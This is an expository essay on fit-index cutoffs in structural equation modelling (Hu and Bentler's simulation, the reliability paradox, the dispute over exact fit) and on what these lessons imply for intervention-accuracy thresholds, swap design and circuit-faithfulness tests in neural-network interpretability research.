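The rules for RMSEA came from Michael Browne and Robert Cudeck's *Alternative Ways of Assessing Model Fit* (1992), which distinguished error of approximation from overall error. Error of approximation is the misfit that would remain even with the best possible parameter values for the whole population. Overall error also includes the effect of estimating those values from a sample. RMSEA estimates the error of approximation per degree of freedom.

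In a 1993 chapter, Browne and Cudeck suggested that an RMSEA of about 0.05 or less indicates close fit and about 0.08 or less a reasonable error of approximation. They did not want to use models above 0.10. A manual for the Amos software, hosted by ManualsOnline, reprints this advice with the caveat that the 0.05 figure rests on "subjective judgment" and can't be regarded as infallible. Browne and Cudeck defended the figure as more reasonable than requiring an RMSEA of exactly zero. That is a fair reason to allow some error, but it doesn't favour 0.05 over 0.04 or 0.07.

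These rules could easily conflict. The three-ability model has a CFI of 0.931, which passes the 0.90 rule, but its RMSEA of 0.092 is outside the "reasonable" band. The number of proposed fit measures added to the difficulty. Revelle cites a 2005 review that lists 40.

### Hu and Bentler's simulation

Hu and Bentler (1999), in *Cutoff criteria for fit indexes in covariance structure analysis*, tried to base cutoffs on evidence about error rates rather than on experience. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, a later paper on computing cutoffs for individual studies, describes the usual method. The researcher invents a population in which the true model is known, draws many random samples from it, fits a model to each sample, and records the fit indices. Doing this with both correct and deliberately wrong models shows how often a given cutoff would reject a correct model or accept a wrong one.

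Hu and Bentler used two populations, each with 15 items and three traits. *The Search for “Optimal” Cutoff Properties* (Sivo, Fan and colleagues, 2006), a partial replication, describes both populations. Each trait had five items with loadings from 0.70 to 0.80, and the correlations between traits were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Every item reflected one trait in the "simple" population, while a few items in the "complex" population also reflected a second trait.

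They fitted three models to the samples from each population. One matched the process that had produced the data, and the other two were misspecified. For the simple population, the first misspecified model set the 0.50 correlation between two traits to zero, and the second also set the 0.40 correlation to zero. For the complex population, the misspecified models left out one or two of the links between an item and its second trait. All the misspecified models therefore omitted correlations or links that existed in the population. None had the wrong number of traits or assigned an item only to a trait it did not measure.

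Each sample had 150, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 people, and there were 200 samples of each size under each of seven data conditions. In one condition, the traits and noise were normally distributed. In others, their distributions had lighter or heavier tails than a normal distribution, or the traits and noise depended on each other without being correlated.

For each possible cutoff, Hu and Bentler counted Type I errors (rejecting the correct model) and Type II errors (accepting a wrong one). A stricter cutoff produces more Type I errors and fewer Type II errors, so they looked for values that kept both reasonably low. The traditional cutoff of 0.90 produced too many Type II errors.

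They also found that no single index was good at catching both kinds of misspecification. SRMR was the most sensitive to missing correlations between traits, while CFI and RMSEA were more sensitive to missing links between items and traits. A rough calculation shows why SRMR is sensitive to missing trait correlations. If a model sets the 0.50 correlation to zero, it implies that none of the five items for one trait correlate with any of the five for the other. Those 25 correlations are actually between about 0.25 and 0.32. If all the other estimates stay at their true values, SRMR is about 0.13.

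Hu and Bentler therefore recommended reporting two indices together, SRMR and one of the others, and accepting a model only if both were good enough. Before concluding that a model fits relatively well, they wrote, a researcher needs values close to these:

- SRMR: 0.08 or lower
- CFI: 0.95 or higher
- RMSEA: 0.06 or lower

They presented the cutoffs as approximate, recommending values "close to" them. At these cutoffs, RMSEA tended to reject too many correct models in small samples, so they preferred other indices for small samples. They also warned that it was difficult to choose one cutoff for an index, because the same value does not work equally well across sample sizes, estimation methods and data distributions.

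In their replication, Sivo and colleagues looked for the strictest cutoff that would still accept every correct model, and found that it became stricter as the sample grew. For CFI it was 0.95 with 150 people, 0.97 with 250 and 0.99 with 1,000. For RMSEA it was about 0.06 with 150 people and 0.02 with 2,500. The recommended values of 0.95 and 0.06 are therefore about as strict as a study of 150 people can use without rejecting any correct model, and a larger study could use stricter ones. Methodologists soon raised this and other objections to using these cutoffs as general rules.

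### How the numbers spread

Hu and Bentler is among the most cited papers in any science. One bibliographic listing counts 102,863 citations, though databases differ on the exact count. Researchers who use SEM now often list the cutoffs in their methods section with a citation and no further argument.

*Development of the Measure of Assessment Self-Efficacy (MASE) for Quizzes and Exams* (2025) is a typical example. It tested a ten-item, two-trait questionnaire about students' confidence in taking quizzes and exams. For "good" fit, it required a CFI above 0.95, an RMSEA below 0.06 and an SRMR below 0.05. For "acceptable" fit, it required a CFI above 0.90, an RMSEA below 0.08 and an SRMR below 0.08. It cited Hu and Bentler and a second source for both sets. But Hu and Bentler had proposed 0.95 for CFI because 0.90 was too lenient, and their SRMR cutoff of 0.08 was a condition for relatively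 good fit.

The exam version of the questionnaire had a CFI of 0.961, an SRMR of 0.039 and an RMSEA of 0.090. The researchers called the fit acceptable and the RMSEA "slightly high", although it was above their own limit for acceptable fit. Under the two-index strategy, the model passes if SRMR is paired with CFI but fails if it is paired with RMSEA.

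## Why those cutoffs misled, and the case for keeping them

Hu and Bentler tested their cutoffs on one kind of model and warned that they might not work for others. Critics soon found a problem even with the models in the original study. Later simulations showed that a poor questionnaire can let a bad model pass a fixed cutoff, while a good questionnaire can make a nearly perfect model fail it.

### Wrong models that fit well enough

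Hu and Bentler's simulation counted a cutoff as wrong whenever it accepted a misspecified model. Marsh, Hau and Wen's *In search of golden rules* (2004) pointed out that many of these models fitted well enough to be acceptable even under Hu and Bentler's new, stricter cutoffs, so by that standard accepting them was correct.

This explains why the chance of rejecting these wrong models fell substantially as samples grew, even though more data should make a wrong model easier to detect. A fit index varies from sample to sample around the value it would have in the whole population. If the population value passes the cutoff, a sample fails only by chance, which happens less often in large samples.

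Intervention accuracy behaves the same way. In the small network with two rotated neurons, the wrong alignment matched the algorithm on 15 of 16 pairs, a true score of 0.94. With a cutoff of 0.90, a researcher would reject that alignment in about 9% of random samples of 50 pairs but in practically no samples of 1,000 pairs, so testing more pairs makes the researcher more likely to accept the wrong alignment.

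Marsh and colleagues objected to the reasoning behind the simulation as well as to its numbers. Hu and Bentler had treated a cutoff like a significance test, which checks whether a model differs at all from the process that produced the data. Researchers want a fit index to measure how large that difference is. A simulation can show how often a cutoff rejects a given model, but someone still has to decide whether that model should be rejected.

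It seems fair to reply that setting a correlation of 0.50 between two traits to zero is a real mistake, and that an index that fails to detect it needs a stricter cutoff. But Sivo and colleagues found that the strictest usable cutoff depends on sample size, so accepting this reply means giving up on one number for all studies.

Marsh and colleagues also found that the indices worked better for comparing nested models, where one model is a restricted version of the other, than for judging a single model. Similarly, the Alpaca study's scores of 0.86 and 0.72 were easier to interpret side by side than either would have been alone.

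### The reliability paradox

The same mistake in a model can look worse when the items measure their traits well than when they measure them badly, which methodologists call the reliability paradox. *What are the weaknesses of the current approaches to evaluate model fit?*, an online guide, calls it the most concerning problem with fixed cutoffs and cites a 2011 paper by Hancock and Mueller, among others.

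The six-item questionnaire about anxiety and irritability shows how this works. Suppose the two traits correlate at 0.7, all six loadings are equal, and a researcher wrongly assumes that all six items measure a single trait. The table gives the fit of the wrong model in the whole population, so sampling error does not affect the three indices.

| Loading of every item | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | Expected chi-square with 200 people |
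|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.951 | 0.020 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.921 | 0.045 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.219 | 0.849 | 0.079 | 95 |

The mistake is the same in every row. With loadings of 0.4, the model passes all three of Hu and Bentler's cutoffs. With loadings of 0.8, it fails badly on RMSEA and CFI and just passes on SRMR. The chi-square test has the same weakness. It rejects this model at values above about 17, so it would usually miss the mistake in the first row and almost always detect it in the last.

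This is because the only sign of a second trait in the data is that items for the same trait correlate more strongly than items for different traits. With loadings of 0.8, those correlations are 0.64 and 0.45. With loadings of 0.4, they are 0.16 and 0.11, so a model that predicts 0.13 for every pair is off by at most 0.03. Noise in the items hides most of the evidence against the model. Vague questions therefore make it easier to "confirm" almost any theory about what they measure.

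Hu and Bentler could not have seen this effect, because all the main loadings in their study were between 0.70 and 0.80. According to the online guide, if they had varied the loadings, they might not have been able to recommend any fixed cutoffs.

*Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit*, an editorial in the *European Journal of Psychological Assessment*, reports a small simulation of the same mistake. The true traits correlated at 0.50 or 0.60, the loadings resembled those of a widely used personality test, and each of the 1,000 samples had 200 people. The standard cutoffs rejected the wrong, one-trait model disappointingly rarely, and RMSEA and SRMR did worst.

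Saris, Satorra and van der Veld (2009), in *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?*, showed that the cutoffs can go wrong in both directions. In one of their examples, a researcher treats two traits that correlate at 0.95 as one, a mistake that would make no practical difference. Most of the measures, though not CFI, still reject the model once the loadings exceed 0.8. With two items per trait, RMSEA is about 0.02 for loadings of 0.6, 0.07 for 0.8, and 0.15 for 0.9.

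Another of their examples involves a serious mistake. A variable $x$ influences both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and an unmeasured cause also makes them rise and fall together. A researcher who leaves out the unmeasured cause will estimate that $y_1$ has an effect of 0.2 on $y_2$, when it has none. With 400 people, this model passes every fit measure. RMSEA exceeds 0.05 only if the direct effect of $x$ on $y_2$ is above 0.7, an effect unrelated to the mistake.

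Moshagen and Auerswald (2018), in *On Congruence and Incongruence of Measures of Fit in Structural Equation Modeling*, replied that the paradox depends on how we define "the same mistake". If we hold the minimum of the fit function constant, RMSEA does not change with the loadings. If we hold the average gap between observed and implied correlations constant, higher loadings raise RMSEA when the model is wrong about which items measure which trait, and lower it when the model is wrong about how the traits relate. They suggest that disagreement between indices can therefore help researchers find the source of the misfit.

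Their first result is nearly true by definition, because RMSEA is computed from the minimum of the fit function. The second is more informative. But a psychologist's claim that anxiety and irritability are one trait is about the traits, and it is equally wrong in all three rows of the table.

### Six million simulated datasets

In the largest study of the problem, *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 6,048 scenarios. In some scenarios they fitted a one-trait model to data from one trait or from two. In others they fitted a two-trait model to data in which some items reflected both traits, though the model linked those items to only one. They varied the loadings (0.4, 0.6 or 0.8), the number of people (200, 500 or 2,000), the number of items, the number and distribution of answer options,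 and the estimation method.

All the indices correctly got worse as the mistakes got larger, but they also responded to features of the study unrelated to any mistake. In misspecified models, an index was often more strongly associated with the loadings or the correlation between traits than with the misspecification itself.

Groskurth and colleagues worked out which cutoff would wrongly reject a correct model 5% of the time. For a one-trait model with six items, 200 people and loadings of 0.4, that CFI cutoff was 0.813 in one scenario. With loadings of 0.8 and nothing else changed, it was 0.979. The usual cutoff of 0.95 is therefore far too strict for the first case and too lenient for the second.

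Lowering the cutoff to 0.813 would not fix the study with poor items, because the wrong one-trait model would also pass in most samples. Its population CFI is 0.951, as the first row of the table above shows. With items that noisy and only 200 people, no CFI cutoff can separate the right model from the wrong one.

The researchers were surprised that, when the two traits were correlated, the fit looked better as the model left out more of the links between items and their second trait. The estimation procedure had compensated for the missing links by raising its estimate of the correlation between the traits. The true correlation was 0.30, but the typical estimate was 0.46 when the model left out such links for 17% of the items and 0.54 when it left them out for 33%.

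Groskurth and colleagues strongly discourage judging a model by fixed cutoffs and recommend computing cutoffs for each study instead. Their simulation covers only models with one or two traits, at most 12 items and two kinds of mistake. It also provides some evidence in favour of the indices. In correct models, the features of the study explained at most 27% of the variation in CFI and RMSEA, compared with more than 80% for SRMR and chi-square. Sample size mattered less than earlier studies had suggested.

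### How researchers use the cutoffs

In *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023) surveyed 1,011 models from 221 studies published in *Psychological Assessment* between 2015 and 2020. The studies' researchers reported CFI for 99% of the models and RMSEA for 97%, but the chi-square test for only 34%. In 91% of the models, they assumed that each item reflects only one trait.

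Whether these models count as acceptable depends heavily on which cutoffs are used. Goretzko and colleagues took the best-fitting model from each study and found that 64.5% were unacceptable under one published set of cutoffs, while only 9% were unusable under a more lenient set. They could compute tailored cutoffs for just 34 models, partly because few studies reported all the loadings.

Other reviews found similar habits. The editorial on psychological assessment cites a 2009 review in which almost 60% of studies explicitly used Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, with no sign that researchers had heeded the warnings against applying them strictly. *A literature review of model fit and model comparisons* covers more than 2,000 factor analyses in organizational science. It describes researchers who reinterpret what counts as good fit, combine indices inadvisably and fail to compare models effectively,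 all of which would be misuse even if the cutoffs were sound.

McNeish (2023) argued in slides for a talk that Hu and Bentler's guidelines now essentially determine what psychologists call good or bad measurement. If so, the quality of the field's knowledge depends partly on how well the guidelines work. McNeish later wrote an article for the *Annual Review of Psychology* on 25 years of using them to validate questionnaires. Tutorials such as *Abandon All Thumbs Ye Who Model* (Palíšek, Chvojka and Literová, 2025) still discourage researchers from relying on these cutoffs.

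*The Answer is “No”*, a comment on an earlier paper about replacing the cutoffs, says that editors, reviewers and authors keep using them because "nothing else more quickly answers a model fit question".

### The 2007 dispute over exact fit

Barrett (2007), in *Structural equation modelling*, argued that the chi-square test of exact fit is the only real test of a structural equation model. The test can show that the gap between model and data is larger than chance would produce. A fit index only describes the size of the gap, and someone then has to decide whether that size is acceptable. Barrett recommended "banning ALL such indices from ever appearing in any paper" as evidence that a model is acceptable. The journal *Personality and Individual Differences* published the proposal together with replies from other methodologists.

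Barrett accepted that in large samples the exact test can reject a model over discrepancies that don't matter to the theory. Barrett proposed comparing models by how well they predict outcomes the theory is about, and argued that if there is nothing to predict, the choice between the models has no scientific value.

McIntosh (2007), in *Rethinking fit assessment in structural equation modelling*, agreed that researchers should look for the causes of a significant chi-square and thought that indices added little, but denied that accurate prediction could replace that search. For example, the model with the false effect of $y_1$ on $y_2$ can predict $y_2$ from $y_1$ quite well, because the two rise and fall together, but it is wrong about what would happen if someone changed $y_1$. Task accuracy can't replace intervention accuracy for much the same reason.

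Hayduk, Cummings and colleagues (2007), in *Testing! testing! one, two, three*, thought Barrett had conceded too much. They called Barrett's recommendations seriously flawed and urged more attention to the chi-square test. They also saw scientific value in reporting models that fail, because a failed model can discredit a theory.

*Shame for disrespecting evidence* (Hayduk, 2014) gave the fullest defence of exact testing. It argues that the amount of misfit is not a reliable guide to how serious a model's mistake is. Reversing the direction of a cause in a model may not change the fit at all. If a badly wrong model fits perfectly, a small change to it will produce another badly wrong model with only slight misfit. So a researcher who finds slight misfit, beyond what chance would produce, cannot assume that the mistake is slight.

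Hayduk also rejected the common claim that every model fails the test if the sample is large enough. For a correct model with 40 degrees of freedom, chi-square averages about 40 whether the sample has 300 people or 30,000. It grows with the sample only if the model is wrong or an assumption fails, such as that the data are normally distributed. A larger sample also makes the pattern of misfit more stable, which helps researchers trace its source.

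The best argument on the other side is that almost no model of human traits is exactly correct. Goretzko and colleagues note that a large enough study will therefore reject almost any such model, even if the misfit is negligible. They also argue that the required fit depends on the use. A slightly wrong model may be good enough for comparing two groups' averages, but a clinician who diagnoses individuals needs a better one.

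In *Understanding the limitations of global fit assessment in structural equation modeling*, Steiger (2007) called Barrett's ban "unnecessarily regressive" and predicted that researchers would probably ignore it. Bentler (2007), in *On tests and indices for evaluating structural models*, responded with eight recommendations for better reporting that differed substantially from Barrett's. In *Structural equation modeling made difficult*, Millsap (2007) agreed that the current thresholds were indefensible but wanted to keep the indices. Millsap proposed that researchers state in advance how much misspecification they could accept, then use a simulation to decide whether to retain the model.

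Hayduk's central argument seems right, and the example of the false effect supports it. But if a badly wrong model can fit perfectly, it can also pass the exact test. A non-significant chi-square is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct, though a significant one is a good reason to investigate. Defenders of approximate fit are right that some mistakes don't matter, but they need more than the value of an index to identify which ones. *Structural Models and the Art of Approximation* makes the related point that a model can approximate reality well in some respects and badly in others, so neither a significance test nor a single overall index is an adequate basis for accepting it.

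Steiger's prediction was accurate. Nearly all the models Goretzko and colleagues collected were reported with a CFI, but only a third were reported with the test Barrett wanted researchers to rely on. The dispute continues in political science. *Rethinking Structural Equation Modeling in Political Science* (Zheng, 2025) recommends always reporting both chi-square and the fit indices, with priority given to chi-square. The indices can serve as supporting information when chi-square is slightly or moderately above its degrees of freedom, but they are likely to mislead when it is far above.

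### The case for keeping the cutoffs

The criticism is strong, but it doesn't show that researchers would do better without cutoffs. Zheng describes a worry that researchers cherry-pick by reporting only the indices that favour their model. Without agreed cutoffs, they could also choose the standard each index has to meet. A researcher whose RMSEA is 0.09 now has to explain why it is above 0.06.

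There is also some evidence that the cutoffs work for studies like the one they came from. Groskurth and colleagues acknowledge that 0.95 may be accurate enough in some circumstances. The better methods are also harder to use. A reader needs a published model's loadings to compute a tailored cutoff for it, and many papers omit them, whereas anyone can compare a CFI with 0.95.

These reasons support using a cutoff to prompt questions more than they support using it as a standard of proof, mainly because of the reliability paradox. A fixed cutoff for RMSEA or SRMR can favour the study with the worse questionnaire, whereas a cutoff that was merely too strict or too lenient would still favour better models.

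### What carries over to networks

Interpretability researchers can intervene, whereas psychologists usually have to infer causes from correlations. This removes the most troubling examples in the SEM dispute. The order of a network's layers fixes the direction of the causal arrows between them. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ were parts of a network, a researcher could overwrite $y_1$, leave the input alone and see that $y_2$ didn't change.

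The researcher still has to overwrite the right part of the network. A learned alignment for $y_1$ may select a part of the internal state that also carries the unmeasured cause. The swap would then change both, and the false effect would reappear.

Sample size is also much less of a constraint. A psychologist may struggle to recruit 200 people, but a researcher with a small network can run a million swaps in an afternoon. That removes most of the sampling error and the other difficulties of small samples, though it makes the remaining problems worse. With that many swaps, a test of exact agreement will reject almost every trained network, and a wrong algorithm with a true score of 0.94 will pass a cutoff of 0.90 every time. More swaps also don't help the researcher decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

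Something like the reliability paradox remains. Suppose a network always answers correctly, and a swap produces only 60% of the output changes that the algorithm predicts. Suppose also that the network's output stays the same whenever the algorithm predicts no change. The score then depends on how often the algorithm predicts a change:

| Share of pairs with a predicted change | Score if the swap produces 60% of the changes | Score if the swap has no effect |
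|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The swap works equally badly in both rows, but it passes a cutoff of 0.90 in the first row and fails it in the second. Undemanding pairs hide a mistake because they leave few changes for the algorithm to predict, much as noisy items hide one by leaving little correlation for the model to explain. The parallel is incomplete because a poorly chosen alignment usually lowers intervention accuracy, whereas poor items tend to improve RMSEA and SRMR.

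Flexible parts of a hypothesis can hide mistakes in both fields. In the simulation by Groskurth and colleagues, a higher estimate of the correlation between traits compensated for links missing from the model. Similarly, an alignment map trained to produce matches may compensate for a wrong algorithm. RMSEA penalizes extra free parameters, but intervention accuracy does not, so a score of 0.93 is treated the same whether the alignment map has ten adjustable numbers or a million.

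SEM researchers' worst mistake was applying cutoffs from one design to very different ones. The 0.9 rule for intervention accuracy has even less support than Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, since nobody appears to have derived it from a simulation. Interpretability researchers are well placed to do better, because they can build networks known to implement an algorithm, or known not to, and measure the intervention accuracy of each kind on the task they care about.

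Hayduk's advice to investigate every failure is also easier for interpretability researchers to follow than for psychologists. Interpretability researchers know exactly which pairs the swap failed on and can run each of them again with one thing changed, whereas a psychologist with a significant chi-square has a table of correlations and may need new participants to test an explanation.

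## Deciding which interventions and outputs the score covers

A cutoff for intervention accuracy, like a cutoff for a fit index, can mislead when experimental designs differ. Two people testing the same algorithm on the same network may choose different inputs and variables to swap, change different amounts of the internal state at once, and use different criteria for whether two outputs match. Any of these choices can move a score across a cutoff of 0.90.

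### Mild and severe swaps

Asiaee measured the effect of severity on a network that has two hidden layers of 512 units and recognises handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Asiaee built smaller networks by keeping only some units of the second layer, and treated each one as a simplified account of the full network. Each test used two images and a random subset of the kept units. Asiaee gave both networks the first image, but set the chosen units to the values they take on the second. The test was a match if both networks then output the same digit.

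Every kept unit had the same chance of joining the swap. These are the scores with 256 units kept:

| How the smaller network was made | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most between images | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A cutoff of 0.90 accepts all three networks in the first column and rejects all three in the second. It even accepts the random choice of units when swaps are mild. (A fourth method scored about 0.10, the level of guessing among ten digits, at both severities, so the mild test can reject something.)

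The mild test is easy because a swap probability of 0.1 changes only about 26 units. Most activations in both networks still come from the first image, so both will usually output its digit, whether or not the swapped units play the same role in each. At 0.5, about 128 units change, which is half the layer in the smaller network but only a quarter in the full one, so some of the disagreement may come from the design of the test. Keeping the most variable units probably helps because the discarded units hardly differ between images.

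How severe the swaps should be depends on the claim. Mild swaps suit a claim that the smaller network can stand in for the full one under small disturbances, but a claim about what the units do needs more severe swaps. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both.

Under the same sampling rule, if an algorithm has only two variables and each has a 10% chance of being swapped, 81% of the tests swap nothing. The network passes these just by doing the task correctly. Suppose a network never makes an error on the task, but matches the algorithm on only 60% of the tests that swap something. It scores 0.92 with a 10% chance of swapping each variable and 0.70 with a 50% chance. Researchers should leave tests that swap nothing out of the average.

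### Which inputs supply the pairs

Many researchers test only inputs that the network answers correctly. For example, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses only prompt pairs that a language model answered correctly and by a clear margin. This is reasonable if the claim is about how the network succeeds, but it can raise the score. Suppose a network answers 85% of base inputs correctly, and swaps match the algorithm's predictions on 95% of those inputs and half of the rest. The score is 0.95 with the filter and 0.88 without it.

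The source inputs matter too, because they determine what a swap can change. Research on circuits shows how much such details can affect a result. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling (ablating) everything outside it and measuring how much of the network's behaviour remains. This measure, called faithfulness, differs from intervention accuracy but depends on many of the same choices.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Disabling individual connections instead of whole components raised this figure substantially. The version of the test that best matches the original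 hypothesis disables connections only at the word positions the circuit specifies, and it gave a median well above 100%. Disabling components at every word position lowered the figure, as did replacing their values with ones from a single other prompt instead of an average over many. The figure also depended on the order of the two names.

The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit scores it 2 points above on both. Averaging the points first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Intervention accuracy avoids this particular problem because every test counts as either 0 or 1.

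Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. One connection carried only the characters' positions. Setting its value to zero broke the network, but replacing it with the value from another input changed nothing, because positions are the same for every input. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position is part of the task. They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

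Interchange interventions also can't detect information that is the same in every prompt sampled. If every prompt asks about prices in English, for example, no swap can show whether the aligned part of the network also encodes the language or the topic.

Later work has found similar sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used values from an altered prompt in its main tests and then tried averages. With averages, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two language models and 0.92 in a third. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the amount of noise added to GPT-2 small's input to create the comparison run, which changed both the circuit's error and the set of components in it. Some researchers now check for this routinely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages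 in place of zeros, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares removing components with patching them in two directions.

### One variable at a time or several together

Suppose an algorithm has three variables, and each scores 0.95 when swapped alone. If the failures are independent, the score under the strict rule in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which requires all three swaps to match, is

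$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86.$$

Three independent variables must each score about 0.965 to reach 0.90 together. Ten such variables at 0.95 each would give a strict score of about 0.60.

Swapping all three variables in one run is a different experiment, and the separate scores set no limits on its result. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why. Let $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ be the effects on the output of patching components $A$ and $B$ separately. The effect of patching both is

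$$E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A,B),$$

where $X(A,B)$ is an interaction that appears only when both change. Three components have four possible interactions (three pairs and one triple), and ten have 1,013.

In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, for example, some attention heads, the components that move information between words, have little effect when patched alone but take over from the heads that are normally active when those are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that disabling all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name less than disabling only the 26 in the circuit did.

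A related proof shows that the interaction between one component and the rest of the network is small when the source and base prompts produce similar internal states, and vanishes when the later layers are linear between those states. Swapping a single component is therefore more likely to mislead when the source differs greatly from the base.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which hypotheses single swaps cannot distinguish. Suppose the output depends on two independent internal values, which are $a_0$ and $b_0$ on the base input. A term proportional to $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$ is zero whenever only one of them has changed, so two hypotheses that differ only by this term make the same predictions for swaps changing only one value on that base input. For cubic polynomials in networks with idealised linear connections, single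 swaps miss 3 of the 10 dimensions along which hypotheses can differ when there are two sites, and 40 of 56 when there are five.

These results are for idealised networks. In 185 runs on three real language models, single swaps were always at least partly sensitive to the cubic hypotheses that Kadu and colleagues considered. They also directly tested one connection in the circuit for names, and changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. So interactions can be negligible, but a researcher has to run joint swaps to find out. If the claim is that the network implements the whole algorithm, the joint score matters more than the average of the separate scores.

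### What counts as the same output

The definition of a match can also affect the score, as it did for the digit network. Asiaee compared the rule used above, whether both networks name the same digit, with two measures of how far apart their probabilities for the ten digits are. When the swap probability was 0.2 or less, all three gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99, with no detectable difference between them. At 0.5, the same-digit score was 0.674, while a score based on one of the probability measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.578, and their confidence ranges did not overlap. A cutoff chosen for one of these scores has no clear meaning for the other, because only the same-digit score is a share of matches.

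A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the score also depends on which tokens are compared. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), researchers usually judge a match by the network's most likely token. On their own tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz require only that the network prefer the source's answer to the base's. A swap that damages the network so badly that its most likely token is a comma fails the usual test but can still pass theirs.

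Both rules also omit how strongly the network prefers an answer. Suppose the log odds of the source's answer over the base's are −4 on the base input and +4 on the source input. A swap that carries over the whole difference should raise them by 8, but swaps that raise them by 5 or 24 also count as matches.

Learned alignments often overshoot, moving the output further than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared them with copying the network's entire state at the same location, which involves no learning. At the last state before the output, a learned direction in one small language model moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the alignment to match the full effect of replacing the input instead of training it to make the change as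 large as possible.

The excess therefore came mostly from how the alignment was trained, and counting matches usually doesn't reveal it. I'd be wary of any claim about mechanism that rests on swaps three times as strong as the network's own response.

Researchers can let readers check by reporting, next to the score, the average shift in log odds divided by the shift from copying the whole state.

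### States the network never reaches by itself

A swap combines parts of two runs, sometimes into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$, with one run's state at the right edge and another's at the top. Combining the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a state $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including learned alignments in a reproduction of the Alpaca study, produced states outside the normal distribution.

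An intervention that produces an unusual state is often harmless, because the state has moved in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual state can also activate a pathway that normal inputs don't activate. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the test counts as a match even though the network doesn't normally work that way.

Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models to test whether alignment searches would find them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps from alignments trained on these models depended mainly on planted pathways in a task of choosing "he" or "she". The share was lower on a grammar task, where the models' own signal was stronger.

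In GPT-2, penalising the search for pushing later layers away from their natural states reduced the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate on the pronoun task also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a 90% cutoff would have accepted the misleading alignments and rejected the better ones.

Unmodified networks may rarely have this problem. In them, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on later units outside their normal range. The exception was a deliberately restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure reached about 30% on the grammar task. But the check almost never detected planted pathways that used unusual combinations of individually normal values, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways.

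Researchers still have to decide how to count swaps that produce unusual states. Suppose 930 of 1,000 swaps match. Unusual states occur in 200 of the swaps, and 150 of those match.

| Treatment of the 200 unusual swaps | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them like the others | 0.93 |
| Leave them all out | 0.975 |
| Leave out only the failures | 0.979 |
| Count them all as failures | 0.78 |

Leaving out only the failures is hard to defend. A failure in an unusual state may reflect a fragile network rather than a wrong algorithm, but a success there is equally weak evidence of how the network normally operates. Leaving out all 200 would be fair if researchers could identify which interventions to exclude, but distance from natural states is a poor guide. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that successes that used planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine successes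 were.

A better check is to rerun the network with each later unit held within its normal range and see whether the answer stays the same. The main score should probably include every swap, with a second score that excludes matches that fail this check. Such matches can count in full when the claim is that someone can control the network's output through the aligned part. Grant and colleagues likewise argue that the harm depends on the claim.

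### What to declare before applying a threshold

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, build several of these choices into their definition of abstraction error, so a researcher must state which environments and interventions the error covers before computing it. Intervention accuracy needs a similar declaration. For the hierarchical equality task, it might look like this:

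| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Draw base and sources independently, with equal and unequal pairs of objects equally common. Keep inputs that the network answers wrongly. |
| Swaps | Swap $Y_1$ alone, $Y_2$ alone, and both from separate sources, in equal numbers. Include no empty swaps. |
| Predicted changes | The algorithm predicts a different output on half of the tests of each kind. |
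| Same output | The network's larger output number belongs to the algorithm's answer. Report the average shift in log odds as well. |
| Summary | Give one score for each kind of swap, and apply the threshold to the lowest. |
| Unusual states | Count every test. Give a second score without matches that disappear when later units stay in their normal range. |

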